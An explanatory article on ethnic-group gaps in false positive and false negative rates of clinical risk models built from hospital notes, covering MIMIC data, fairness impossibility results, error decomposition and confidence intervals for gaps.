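# False positive and false negative rate gaps between ethnic groups in clinical models trained on clinical notes

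## Error rates, patient groups and clinical notes

Hospitals use statistical models to estimate how likely a patient is to die during a stay, have a particular disease, misuse alcohol or drugs, or be at psychiatric risk. Some use the free-text notes that doctors and nurses write. These models can miss patients who have the condition (false negatives) or flag patients who don't (false positives). An error-rate gap exists when either error is more common in one ethnic group than in another. A model can have a large gap and still look accurate overall, so researchers count each type of error separately for each group.

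### From note to risk score

A clinical note is free text in a patient's record, such as a nurse's entry during a shift, a radiologist's reading of a scan, or the summary a doctor writes when the patient goes home. Hospitals have introduced many structured forms, but Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) observe in *MIMIC-IV-Note* that staff still rely on free text to communicate with each other, inform patients and record plans of care. The language is terse and full of shorthand ("pt" for "patient", "c/o" for "complains of"), and much of it lists symptoms the patient does not have.

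To build a risk score from notes, researchers first choose an outcome, a set of patients and a time window. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) used notes from the first 48 hours of each stay to predict which of 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital would die in hospital. They excluded discharge notes, which staff write once the outcome is known. They trained the model on half of the data, tuned it on a quarter and tested it on the rest. The reference label, which researchers treat as the truth when they count errors, was the hospital's record of who died. For other outcomes, it may be a billing code, a questionnaire or an expert's reading of the chart.

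Chen and colleagues converted the notes into numbers using word counts weighted by tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A word's weight in a note rises with the number of times it occurs there and falls with the number of notes that contain it, so "lymphoma" counts for more than "patient". They kept the 10,000 most frequent words and fed the weights into a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Counting single words ignores their order, so "denies pain" adds to the count for "pain" just as "severe pain" does.

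BERT-type encoders, neural networks that learn by guessing hidden words, represent each word in the light of its neighbours. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, trained one on notes from the same Boston hospital. It could take in at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, so they cut long notes into pieces, obtained a probability for each piece, and merged the results:

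P = (P_max + P_mean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

Here n is the number of pieces, P_max and P_mean are the highest and average probabilities among them, and c is a constant that the researchers tuned for each task. For example, if a note has ten pieces, c is 5, the highest probability is 0.9 and the average is 0.3, the note scores (0.9 + 0.3 × 2) / 3 = 0.5. The average counts for more in longer notes. The classifier also received the patient's age and three standard scores of illness severity.

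Large language models are the newest of these methods. They can process a long note in full and follow a plain-language instruction, such as to estimate the probability that the patient will die, often without training on the hospital's own cases. But if the model outputs only yes or no, the hospital has no score to adjust.

### Two groups with the same accuracy

A hospital turns a model's scores into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging every patient who scores at or above it. In a made-up example, a model scores 2,000 patients for risk of death in hospital, 1,000 from each of two groups.

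| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Died, flagged (true positives) | 60 | 75 |
| Died, not flagged (false negatives) | 140 | 25 |
| Survived, flagged (false positives) | 20 | 135 |
| Survived, not flagged (true negatives) | 780 | 765 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A table of this kind is a confusion table, and all the basic measures come from it by division.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
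|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group that has the outcome | 200/1,000 = 20% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag | 140/200 = 70% | 25/100 = 25% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags | 20/800 = 2.5% | 135/900 = 15% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of flagged patients who have the outcome | 60/80 = 75% | 75/210 = 36% |
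| Accuracy | share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly | 840/1,000 = 84% | 840/1,000 = 84% |

Many papers report the complements instead. Sensitivity, also called recall, is one minus the FNR, and specificity is one minus the FPR.

The model makes 160 errors in each group, so the last row alone does not show that it fails the two groups in different ways. In group A, 140 of the errors are deaths it failed to predict, and it misses most of the patients who die. In group B, 135 are false alarms, and most of the patients it flags survive. The FNR is 45 percentage points higher in group A, and the FPR is 12.5 points higher in group B.

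Accuracy can also mislead when the outcome is uncommon. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 1,700 of these 2,000 patients, or 85%, which is a higher accuracy than that of the model in the table, but it would miss every death. The FPR alone has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the negative answer has perfect specificity in every group, and therefore no specificity gap. They prioritized the gap in recall partly for this reason and partly because they judged missed cases to be the worse error in a diagnostic tool.

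A practical drawback of the FNR is that its denominator includes only patients with the outcome. Group B has 1,000 patients but only 100 deaths, so its FNR is based on 100 patients and will have a wide confidence interval.

With more than two groups, the size of a gap also depends on which groups are compared. Chen and colleagues define the gap as the absolute difference between two groups' error rates. Zhang and colleagues compare each group with whichever other group differs from it most, so the gap they report is at least as large as it would be if they compared each group only with White patients.

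### Threshold, calibration, AUC and equalized odds

If the hospital lowers the threshold, the model misses fewer deaths but flags more survivors. Raising it has the opposite effect. Error rates therefore depend on both the model and the threshold, so two studies of the same model can report different gaps because they used different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score, a kind of average of PPV and recall, on patients they had set aside for this purpose. A hospital might instead pick the threshold that produces as many alarms as its staff can answer.

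Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a score is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. A score can be well calibrated across all patients but poorly calibrated within each group. For example, 100 patients from each of two groups might receive a score of 30%, and 40 might die in the first group and 20 in the second. Overall, 60 of 200 die, as predicted, but the score is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

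The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Chen and colleagues' word-count model had an AUC of 0.81, so the patient who died had the higher score in about four of five such pairs.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold, which limits its use in a study of error rates. Subtracting the same amount from every score in one group leaves the AUC within that group unchanged, but can sharply raise its FNR at a fixed threshold. Groups with equal AUCs can therefore have very different error rates. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, similarly note that giving each group its own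 additive correction would leave every group's AUC unchanged.

Equalized odds is the condition that FPR and FNR are both equal across groups. Write Y for the outcome (1 if it occurs), Ŷ for the model's decision (1 if it flags the patient) and A for the group. The two rates for a group a are then

FPR_a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) and FNR_a = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a),

and equalized odds holds when neither changes with a. Equal opportunity, in its usual sense, is a weaker condition that requires only equal FNRs, or equivalently equal recall.

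Real models rarely meet either condition exactly, so papers report how far they fall short. Some papers use "EOD" for equalized odds difference and others for equal opportunity difference. In the example above, the equal opportunity difference is 45 points. The equalized odds difference is also 45 points if researchers take the larger of the FNR and FPR gaps, but 28.75 points if they average them. The ambiguity is worse when the groups differ only in false positives. If their FNRs are identical and their FPRs are 12.5 points apart, an "EOD" of zero and an "EOD" of 12.5 points can both be correct. Readers therefore have to find each paper's formula before comparing figures between papers.

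### The MIMIC records

Much of the research on these gaps uses records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removes names and other identifiers and releases the records as MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. Researchers can use them after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement.

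*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of MIMIC that most of the early studies used. The database covers 49,785 hospital admissions of 38,597 adults between 2001 and 2012, and 11.5% of them ended in death in the hospital. Its roughly 2 million notes include nursing notes, doctors' notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports.

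Its successor, *MIMIC-IV*, is larger and also includes emergency patients. Version 3.1, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues released in October 2024, contains 364,627 patients from 2008 to 2022 and 94,458 intensive care stays. *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, a review for critical care nurses, describes the database as a key resource for developing prediction models.

For work on notes, however, MIMIC-IV is in some respects poorer than MIMIC-III. Its text is released separately as MIMIC-IV-Note, which holds 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports but no nursing or progress notes. Researchers therefore cannot use it to predict death from nursing notes written in the first two days, as studies on MIMIC-III did. The note release also dates from January 2023, before the database gained its stays from 2020 to 2022. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in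 *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, report that they removed the Social History section from the discharge summaries to lower the risk of patients being identified. Clinicians usually record smoking, drinking, drug use and living conditions there, so the loss matters for any model of substance misuse.

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap in the years 2008 to 2012, and researchers cannot match patients across them because MIMIC-IV gives every patient a new identifier. Some patients may therefore appear in both databases, so a gap found in both is weaker confirmation than one found in two separate groups of patients. The MIT group has published a subset of MIMIC-III that contains only patients absent from MIMIC-IV, but it comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV.

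### Recorded ethnicity

Every comparison between ethnic groups depends on recorded ethnicity, the entry in the race or ethnicity field of the health record. The patient may have chosen the entry, staff may have assigned it, or the field may be empty. Chen and colleagues call the MIMIC-III field self-reported. MIT's documentation lists its source only as the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer system, and notes that a patient's value occasionally changes between admissions. MIMIC-IV names the column "race", and according to MIT's guide for users of the older database, the ethnicity values changed between the two versions. Official US usage treats Hispanic origin as an ethnicity that can go with any race, but US records often combine the two in one field. MIMIC does this, listing "Hispanic/Latino" beside "White", "Black" and "Asian".

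The category "Other" is the hardest to interpret. In the data of Chen and colleagues, it included 3,761 patients, more than the Asian, Black and Hispanic groups combined, and 18.4% of them died, compared with 10.3% to 14.2% of patients in the other groups. Zhang and colleagues, who used records from the same hospital, attribute the category to poor labelling and call it highly heterogeneous. Missing labels can also be associated with severe illness. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) reports that, in a Stanford cohort of 129,633 inpatients, the small group whose race was unknown had elevated mortality. A plausible reason is that the sickest patients cannot answer questions at registration. An error-rate gap for "Other" may therefore reflect how ill these patients were when they arrived.

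Model performance can also differ among groups within a broad ethnic category. Movva and colleagues examined 418,000 emergency visits to the Boston hospital, where patients could choose either a broad label or a finer one such as "Asian - Chinese", and compared risk scores across 26 finer groups. The scores used structured data, such as vital signs and medical history, but not clinical notes. For 9 of 12 combinations of outcome and performance measure, performance varied more among the finer groups within a broad category than among the four broad categories. For example, the hospital codes Brazilian patients as "White" but admitted them less often than White patients as a whole. The model underestimated their risk, and they had more false negatives and fewer false positives than the White average, which a table with one row for White patients would not show.

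Researchers also define the groups differently. Chen and colleagues sorted all their patients into five groups, whereas Zhang and colleagues left patients of unknown ethnicity out of the comparison. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) compares only Black and White patients, at the Boston hospital and at Columbia. The Stanford study counted patients as Hispanic if the ethnicity field recorded it and used their recorded race otherwise, so a patient recorded as both Black and Hispanic appears there as Hispanic. Each result has to keep its original group labels, because relabelling one study's groups to match another's would treat differently composed groups as the same population.

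## Theory: why error rates differ between groups

Error-rate gaps can arise because a hospital applies one threshold to groups with different score distributions. They also arise when base rates differ or when the notes predict the outcome better in one group than in the other. Some of these gaps would remain even with the best possible model.

### One threshold, two score distributions

Suppose a model's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Every score in group B is 0.3 higher than it would be in group A, and the hospital flags everyone who scores 1.28 or more.

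| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of patients without the outcome | N(0, 1) | N(0.3, 1) |
| Scores of patients with the outcome | N(1.5, 1) | N(1.8, 1) |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| FPR at 1.28 | 10% | 16% |
| FNR at 1.28 | 41% | 30% |

The AUC depends only on the distance between a group's two curves, which is 1.5 in both groups. Both therefore have an AUC of Φ(1.5/√2), or about 0.86, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The error rates depend on where the curves lie relative to the threshold. The FPR is 1 − Φ(1.28) = 10% in group A and 1 − Φ(1.28 − 0.3) = 16% in group B. The FNR is Φ(1.28 − 1.5) = 41% in group A and Φ(1.28 − 1.8) = 30% in group B. Raising the threshold to 1.58 for group B alone would remove both gaps without retraining.

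The base rates determine whether the hospital should set that separate threshold. If 10% of each group has the outcome, then by Bayes' rule a patient who scores exactly 1.28 has a risk of 20% in group A but only 14% in group B. The hospital is then flagging patients in group B at too low a risk, and a higher threshold would correct this. But if the base rate is 10% in group A and 14.8% in group B, a score of 1.28 means a 20% risk in both. With a threshold of 1.58, patients in group B would then need a risk of 28% before the hospital flagged them. The AUCs, FPRs and FNRs are identical in the two situations, so an auditor has to check calibration within each group to distinguish them.

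Chest X-ray models show a similar pattern. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 classifiers, one for each combination of 13 findings (such as pneumonia) and nine public image encoders. They gave each classifier a single threshold, chosen to catch 80% of the positive images in a validation set. None of the 117 models had a statistically significant race difference in AUC at either of two US hospitals, one of which is the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC. The race difference in FPR was significant in 107 models in Boston, where the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 points, and in 54 models at the other hospital, where the median gap was 6 points.

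Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the models raised false alarms on a median of 13% of images without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients. They caught a median of 50% of findings in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% in White patients. The evidence for differences in sensitivity is weaker than for differences in false positive rate, because no race difference in sensitivity was significant within either hospital.

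The AUC result doesn't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. In Boston the median observed difference in AUC was 0.060, but a difference typically had to reach about 0.082 to be statistically significant, so real differences in ranking could have gone undetected. The evidence against retraining as a fix is more direct. Encoders that Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained on racially balanced images had a median FPR gap of 9.6 points, compared with 9.3 points for an encoder with random weights. They did not test whether separate thresholds for each group would do better. They also studied images, so their results don't show how common the pattern is in models that read notes.

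### Base rates and the impossibility results

When base rates differ, no threshold can make all the usual measures equal across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this constraint while examining a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. The developer replied, also correctly, that the PPV was similar in both groups.

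The derivation only requires counting. In a group of n patients with base rate p, np patients have the outcome and the model flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives np(1 − FNR) true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the n(1 − p) patients without the outcome gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

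If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. (The exceptions are trivial, such as a model that raises no false alarms.) In Chen and colleagues' intensive care data, 10.3% of Hispanic patients and 18.4% of patients in the "Other" category died. Suppose a model had a PPV of 50% and an FNR of 30% in both groups. Among 1,000 Hispanic patients, it would flag 72 of the 103 who die and raise 72 false alarms among the 897 who survive, an FPR of 8%. Among 1,000 "Other" patients, it would flag 129 of the 184 who die and raise 129 false alarms among the 816 who survive, an FPR of 16%.

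The hospital can choose which measure to leave unequal. With the Hispanic group fixed at a PPV of 50%, an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 8%, the "Other" group would have these values:

| Measures kept equal | FPR, "Other" | FNR, "Other" | PPV, "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 16% | 30% | 50% |
| PPV and FPR | 8% | 64% | 50% |
| FPR and FNR | 8% | 30% | 66% |

If the PPV and FPR were equalized here, the model would miss nearly two-thirds of the deaths in the "Other" group. If both error rates were equalized instead, a flagged patient would have a 50% risk of death in one group and a 66% risk in another, so a doctor would have to know the patient's group to interpret the flag. Chouldechova thought that unequal PPVs might be the best compromise in at least some cases.

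Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same for people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

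A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of patients with the outcome and x the average score of patients without it. In a calibrated group the average score over all patients equals the base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If two groups have different base rates but the same y, they can have the same x only when prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0). With the two mortality rates above and y = 0.5, survivors would have an average score of 5.7% in the Hispanic group and 11.3% in the "Other" group. Better prediction narrows the difference, and at y = 0.8 the averages would be 2.3% and 4.5%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

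Later work has mostly refined these results. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) turns the theorem into an equation that links miscalibration and unequal average scores to the model's squared error and the difference in base rates. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), Stewart and colleagues (2024) showed that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

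The conflict can be avoided only in narrow cases. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) with working out when scores can be calibrated in each group while the yes-or-no decisions made from them have equal error rates. The 2026 paper itself shows that equal error rates and equal PPVs can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. That condition may be realistic for law-breaking, but not for outcomes patients do not choose, such as death in intensive care.

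### Adding race as a predictor

The theorems don't determine which measures will be unequal in a particular model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked this out for an ideal model, which always gives the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. The answer depends on how the groups differ and on whether the inputs include the patient's group. The table gives their results for a model without that input, with examples from clinical notes.

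| How the groups differ | Example | Same calibration in each group? | Equal FPR and FNR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group arrives sicker, but the same note means the same risk in both | Yes | Not in general |
| Label shift | A disease is more common in one group, but patients who have it have similar notes in both | Not in general | Yes |
| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common, but staff describe it differently | Not in general | Not in general |
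| Outcome shift | The notes are alike, but the same note means a higher risk in one group | Not in general | Not in general |

An ideal model that uses the patient's group is calibrated in every group in all four cases, but its error rates may differ between groups in any of them. Label shift shows most clearly how adding the group as an input can improve calibration but make error rates unequal. Suppose that groups A and B both have the score distributions of group A in the first example, but have base rates of 10% and 14.8%. Without the group as an input, the model has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 41% in both groups, and it understates the risk in group B. With the group as an input, the correct adjustment is to add 0.3 to every score in group B. This raises group B's FPR to 16% and lowers its FNR to 30%, as in the first table.

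*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of movement in real patients, although it used structured data and no notes. The team followed 4,230 patients in Southern California after surgery for colorectal cancer and predicted recurrence within three years from variables such as tumour stage, with and without race and ethnicity. The model with race also allowed the effect of race to vary by stage. The team judged a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test, so they set the threshold at a risk of only 5%, which explains the very high false positive rates.

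| Group | Recurrence | FPR without race | FPR with race | FNR without race | FNR with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 9.5% | 69.1% | 64.1% | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Black or African American | 13.8% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian, or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 64.4% | 81.9% | 10.0% | 1.6% |

In the three groups with more recurrences than White patients, the FPR rose and the FNR fell. Among White patients, the FPR fell and the FNR rose. The overall AUC stayed at 0.75. The gap in PPV between the best and worst groups narrowed from 7.1 to 4.9 points, while the gap in FPR grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points. This is the kind of trade-off that Chouldechova's identity describes.

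Khor and colleagues concluded that including race improved fairness on several measures, among them the FNR. But the improvement in the FNR could easily be chance. The spread between groups went from 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 17.4) to 7.6 (4.0 to 14.4), and the Asian, Hawaiian, or Pacific Islander group had only about 60 recurrences. The evidence that including race widened the spread in FPR is much stronger, since the intervals, 2.8 to 12 without race and 13.4 to 22.1 with it, do not overlap. Calibration is a stronger reason to include race. The model without race was poorly calibrated for Black patients, with a slope of 1.51 where 1 is ideal, and adding race brought the slope to 1.09. Yet by net benefit, which weighs cases found against false alarms, the model with race did better for Hispanic and Asian, Hawaiian, or Pacific Islander patients and worse for Black and White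 patients.

### Do unequal error rates mean unfair treatment?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that an error-rate gap often reflects each group's risk distribution more than the quality of decisions. If a hospital flags every patient whose true risk exceeds 20%, it treats equally risky patients alike. When each type of error is equally harmful for every patient, that rule also gives the best result for each patient. However, false positive and false negative rates are averages that include patients far from the threshold, so they usually differ between groups with different risk distributions. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

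For example, suppose a model flags 135 of the 900 survivors in one group, an FPR of 15%. The next year the hospital also admits 900 very low-risk patients from that group for routine observation. The model flags none of them, and they all survive. The FPR falls to 7.5%, although the model has not changed.

Making predictions worse for one group can equalize FPRs. In Florida court data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found a much higher FPR for Black than for white defendants, although the AUCs were almost the same (0.76 and 0.75). They then grouped low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together and gave them all the average score. This equalized the FPRs but lowered the AUC for Black defendants to 0.57, only slightly better than chance (0.50).

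This is a good argument against inferring discrimination from a gap alone, but it takes the base rates as given. Unequal care or unequal recording may have produced those rates, and these two causes have different consequences. If patients from one group die more often because they reach hospital later or receive less treatment, their high scores are accurate. Lowering those scores to equalize the FPR would leave patients who are in danger unflagged. The injustice lies in the earlier care, and a calibrated model does not correct it. Khor and colleagues similarly attribute differences in the risk of cancer recurrence to systemic racism, and they call the inclusion of race a practical, short-term measure that cannot replace action on the causes.

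Unequal recording is a more serious problem for the argument because it makes the measured risk wrong. If doctors record a condition in every patient who has it in one group but in only half of those in another, a model that reproduces the records perfectly will have a measured FNR of zero in both groups but miss half the true cases in the second. Corbett-Davies and Goel call such label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Chouldechova gives a similar warning about offenders whom the police never catch. Pfohl and colleagues add that nobody can detect this kind of error from the observed data without knowing how it arose. The appeal to risk distributions is therefore more convincing for in-hospital deaths, which are recorded reliably, than for substance misuse or psychiatric diagnoses, which enter the record only if a clinician asks and writes down the answer.

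### Noise, bias and variance

A group's base rate fixes the average of its risk distribution, but the spread of that distribution depends on how well the available information predicts the outcome. If notes are less informative for one group, even an ideal model will give that group's patients scores closer to the group's average. Chen and colleagues show how to separate this cause of error rate gaps from faults in the model or a shortage of training data.

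Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different sample of patients. For any note there is a best possible yes-or-no prediction, and there is also a majority vote among the trained models. Errors that remain even with the best possible prediction are noise. Bias occurs where the majority vote differs from the best prediction, and variance is the disagreement of individual models with the majority vote. The expected error of group a, whether FPR, FNR or overall error, is then

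error_a = N_a + B_a + V_a,

and the expected gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)|.

The terms are weighted averages over patients, and some of the weights can be negative. For example, when the majority vote is wrong for a patient, a model that disagrees with it is right, so variance reduces the error. Differences between the groups can also cancel, so the gap might be zero even though the notes are less informative for one group and the model fits the other badly.

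| Term | Possible form in clinical notes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Staff took histories without an interpreter, so the notes on some patients lack facts that predict the outcome | Collect other information, such as laboratory results or a fuller history |
| Bias | A word-count model misreads denied symptoms, which staff record more often in one group | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | The training data include few patients from one group | Collect more training data, especially from that group |

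The noise term matters most for deciding whether a gap is avoidable. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it gains new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. To close the gap, differences in bias and variance must exactly offset the difference in noise, and the best possible classifier has neither bias nor variance. Forcing equal error rates on a model that is already close to the best possible therefore makes its predictions worse for some patients. Some methods do this by randomizing predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as severity scoring.

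The noise term reflects base rates as well as how informative the notes are. The decomposition counts all errors equally, so its best possible classifier flags a patient only when the risk exceeds 50%. If an outcome is rarer in one group, a smaller share of that group's cases will exceed this threshold, and the noise part of the group's FNR will be higher even if its notes are just as informative.

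A score that is systematically too high for one group, as in the first example with equal base rates, adds bias. A hospital can address this by recalibrating the score or changing the threshold, without building a new model. Training a separate model for each group may also reduce bias, but it increases variance because each model learns from fewer patients. When Chen and colleagues trained separate models, error rates rose in both groups. In the colorectal cancer study, separate models lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.74 among Black patients and from 0.72 to 0.68 among Hispanic patients.

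Small groups are especially prone to error from variance. The half of the Boston intensive care data used for training would contain roughly 40 deaths among Asian patients and more than 1,200 among White patients, while the model had 10,000 word weights to learn. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Noise and bias are much harder to separate when the input is text, because few patients have notes similar enough to compare. But noise cancels out when researchers compare two models that use the same inputs, so they can still tell which model has the larger difference in bias between groups.

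A learning curve roughly estimates how far additional data would reduce each group's error. Researchers train the model on increasingly large samples and fit the curve αn^(−β) + δ to each group's error, where n is the number of patients. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, because of noise and any lasting bias. In census data on income, Chen and colleagues found that the FNR gap between men and women fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in FNR and 8 in FPR. For intensive care patients with cancer, they expected little benefit from more notes and recommended adding laboratory results and a more detailed patient history.

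## Statistical tests: when a gap is larger than chance

Two groups with the same true error rate will almost never show exactly the same rate in a test set, so an auditor needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce before looking for a cause. In hospital data, chance can produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more between ethnic groups, because the smaller groups contain few patients with the outcome.

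### An interval for one error rate

Write p̂ for the observed rate and n for the number of patients in its denominator (those with the outcome for the FNR, those without it for the FPR). The simple 95% confidence interval, also called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

The formula breaks down when n is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose 21 patients in a group die and the model misses 19 of them. The FNR is 90%, and the Wald interval runs from 78% to an impossible 103%. If the model missed all 21, the interval would shrink to the single point 100%, as if 21 patients had settled the matter. The Wilson interval has neither fault:

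[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

It gives 71% to 97% for 19 of 21 and 85% to 100% for 21 of 21.

The number of patients needed to use the simple method safely depends on the measure. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) concerns a different quantity, the extent to which equally good clinical models disagree about the same patient. In its simulations, the error rates of Wald methods were far from their stated values in very small subgroups and closer to them at about 200 patients.

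### The difference between two groups

To test a gap, divide it by its standard error:

z = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) / √(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂).

The gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Chen and colleagues give this z-test in an appendix and recommend other methods for small samples.

One such method is the Newcombe interval, which combines the two groups' Wilson intervals. If those run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, and d is the observed difference, then

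lower limit = d − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

upper limit = d + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²).

Suppose a model misses 14 of 21 deaths in one group (67%) and 308 of 616 in another (50%). The 17-point gap is not statistically significant (z = 1.59). The Wilson intervals for the two miss rates are 45% to 83% and 46% to 54%, and the Newcombe interval for the gap is −5 to 33 points. The Wald interval for the gap, −4 to 37 points, is symmetrical around the estimate and extends a little too high.

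A hospital may also want to know whether a new model has a smaller gap than the old one. This is harder to test because a gap is an absolute value. If one model misses deaths 5 percentage points more often in group A than in group B, and the other does the reverse, their gaps are the same size even though their signed gaps are 10 points apart. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the gaps differ in size only if both the difference and the sum of the two signed gaps are significantly different from zero.

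### Counting deaths in MIMIC-III

From the group sizes and death rates that Chen and colleagues report, the test quarter of their intensive care data would contain roughly these numbers:

| | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|
| All patients in the study | 583 | 18,377 |
| Died in hospital | 83 (14.2%) | 2,463 (13.4%) |
| Deaths in the test quarter | 21 | 616 |
| Survivors in the test quarter | 125 | 3,979 |

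Suppose the model misses half of the deaths in both groups. The standard error of the FNR gap is

√(0.25/21 + 0.25/616) = 0.111,

and the 95% interval is the observed gap plus or minus 22 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 21 Asian deaths. With an unlimited supply of White patients the margin would only fall from 21.7 to 21.4 points. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, accordingly treat the number of positive cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size for a comparison of this kind.

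The minimum detectable gap is larger than the margin of error, because a study should have a good chance of finding a gap of that size. For 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result), the usual formula is

minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error,

which gives 31 points here. If the model missed 50% of White deaths and 70% of Asian deaths, a test of this size would find the gap only about half the time. Finding a 10-point gap reliably would take about 290 Asian deaths, or some 2,000 Asian patients in the test set alone. The whole study had 583.

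False positive rates are much easier to compare than false negative rates. If the FPR is 10% in both groups, the margin for the gap is 5 points and the minimum detectable gap is 8 points. Most of the improvement comes from having 125 Asian survivors instead of 21 deaths. The larger sample would cut the margin from 22 to 9 points even if the FPR were 50%. The rest comes from the low FPR, since rates near zero vary less from sample to sample. A study can therefore find a significant FPR gap and no significant FNR gap even when the FNR gap is larger. This may partly explain why the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues found many significant race differences in FPR and none in sensitivity.

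### Resampling patients

These formulas treat every observation as independent. Notes are not, since one patient may have dozens, and a model that misreads one of them will probably misread others. The bootstrap can allow for this if the auditor resamples patients:

1. List the patients in the test set and keep all of each patient's notes and predictions together.
2. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many patients as the test set. Some will appear two or three times and others not at all.
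3. Calculate each group's FNR and FPR in the new sample, with the model and threshold unchanged, and subtract.
4. Repeat the draw and the calculation, for example 2,000 times.
5. Sort the 2,000 gaps and discard the lowest 50 and the highest 50. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Drawing separately within each group keeps the group sizes fixed, which helps when one group is small.

Resampling notes instead of patients makes the interval too narrow. If each patient has m notes and the errors on one patient's notes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent notes. Suppose the 21 patients who died have five notes each, the model scores every note separately, and ρ is 0.6. Treating the 105 notes as independent gives a margin of about 10 points around an FNR of 50%, but the correct margin is about 18 points.

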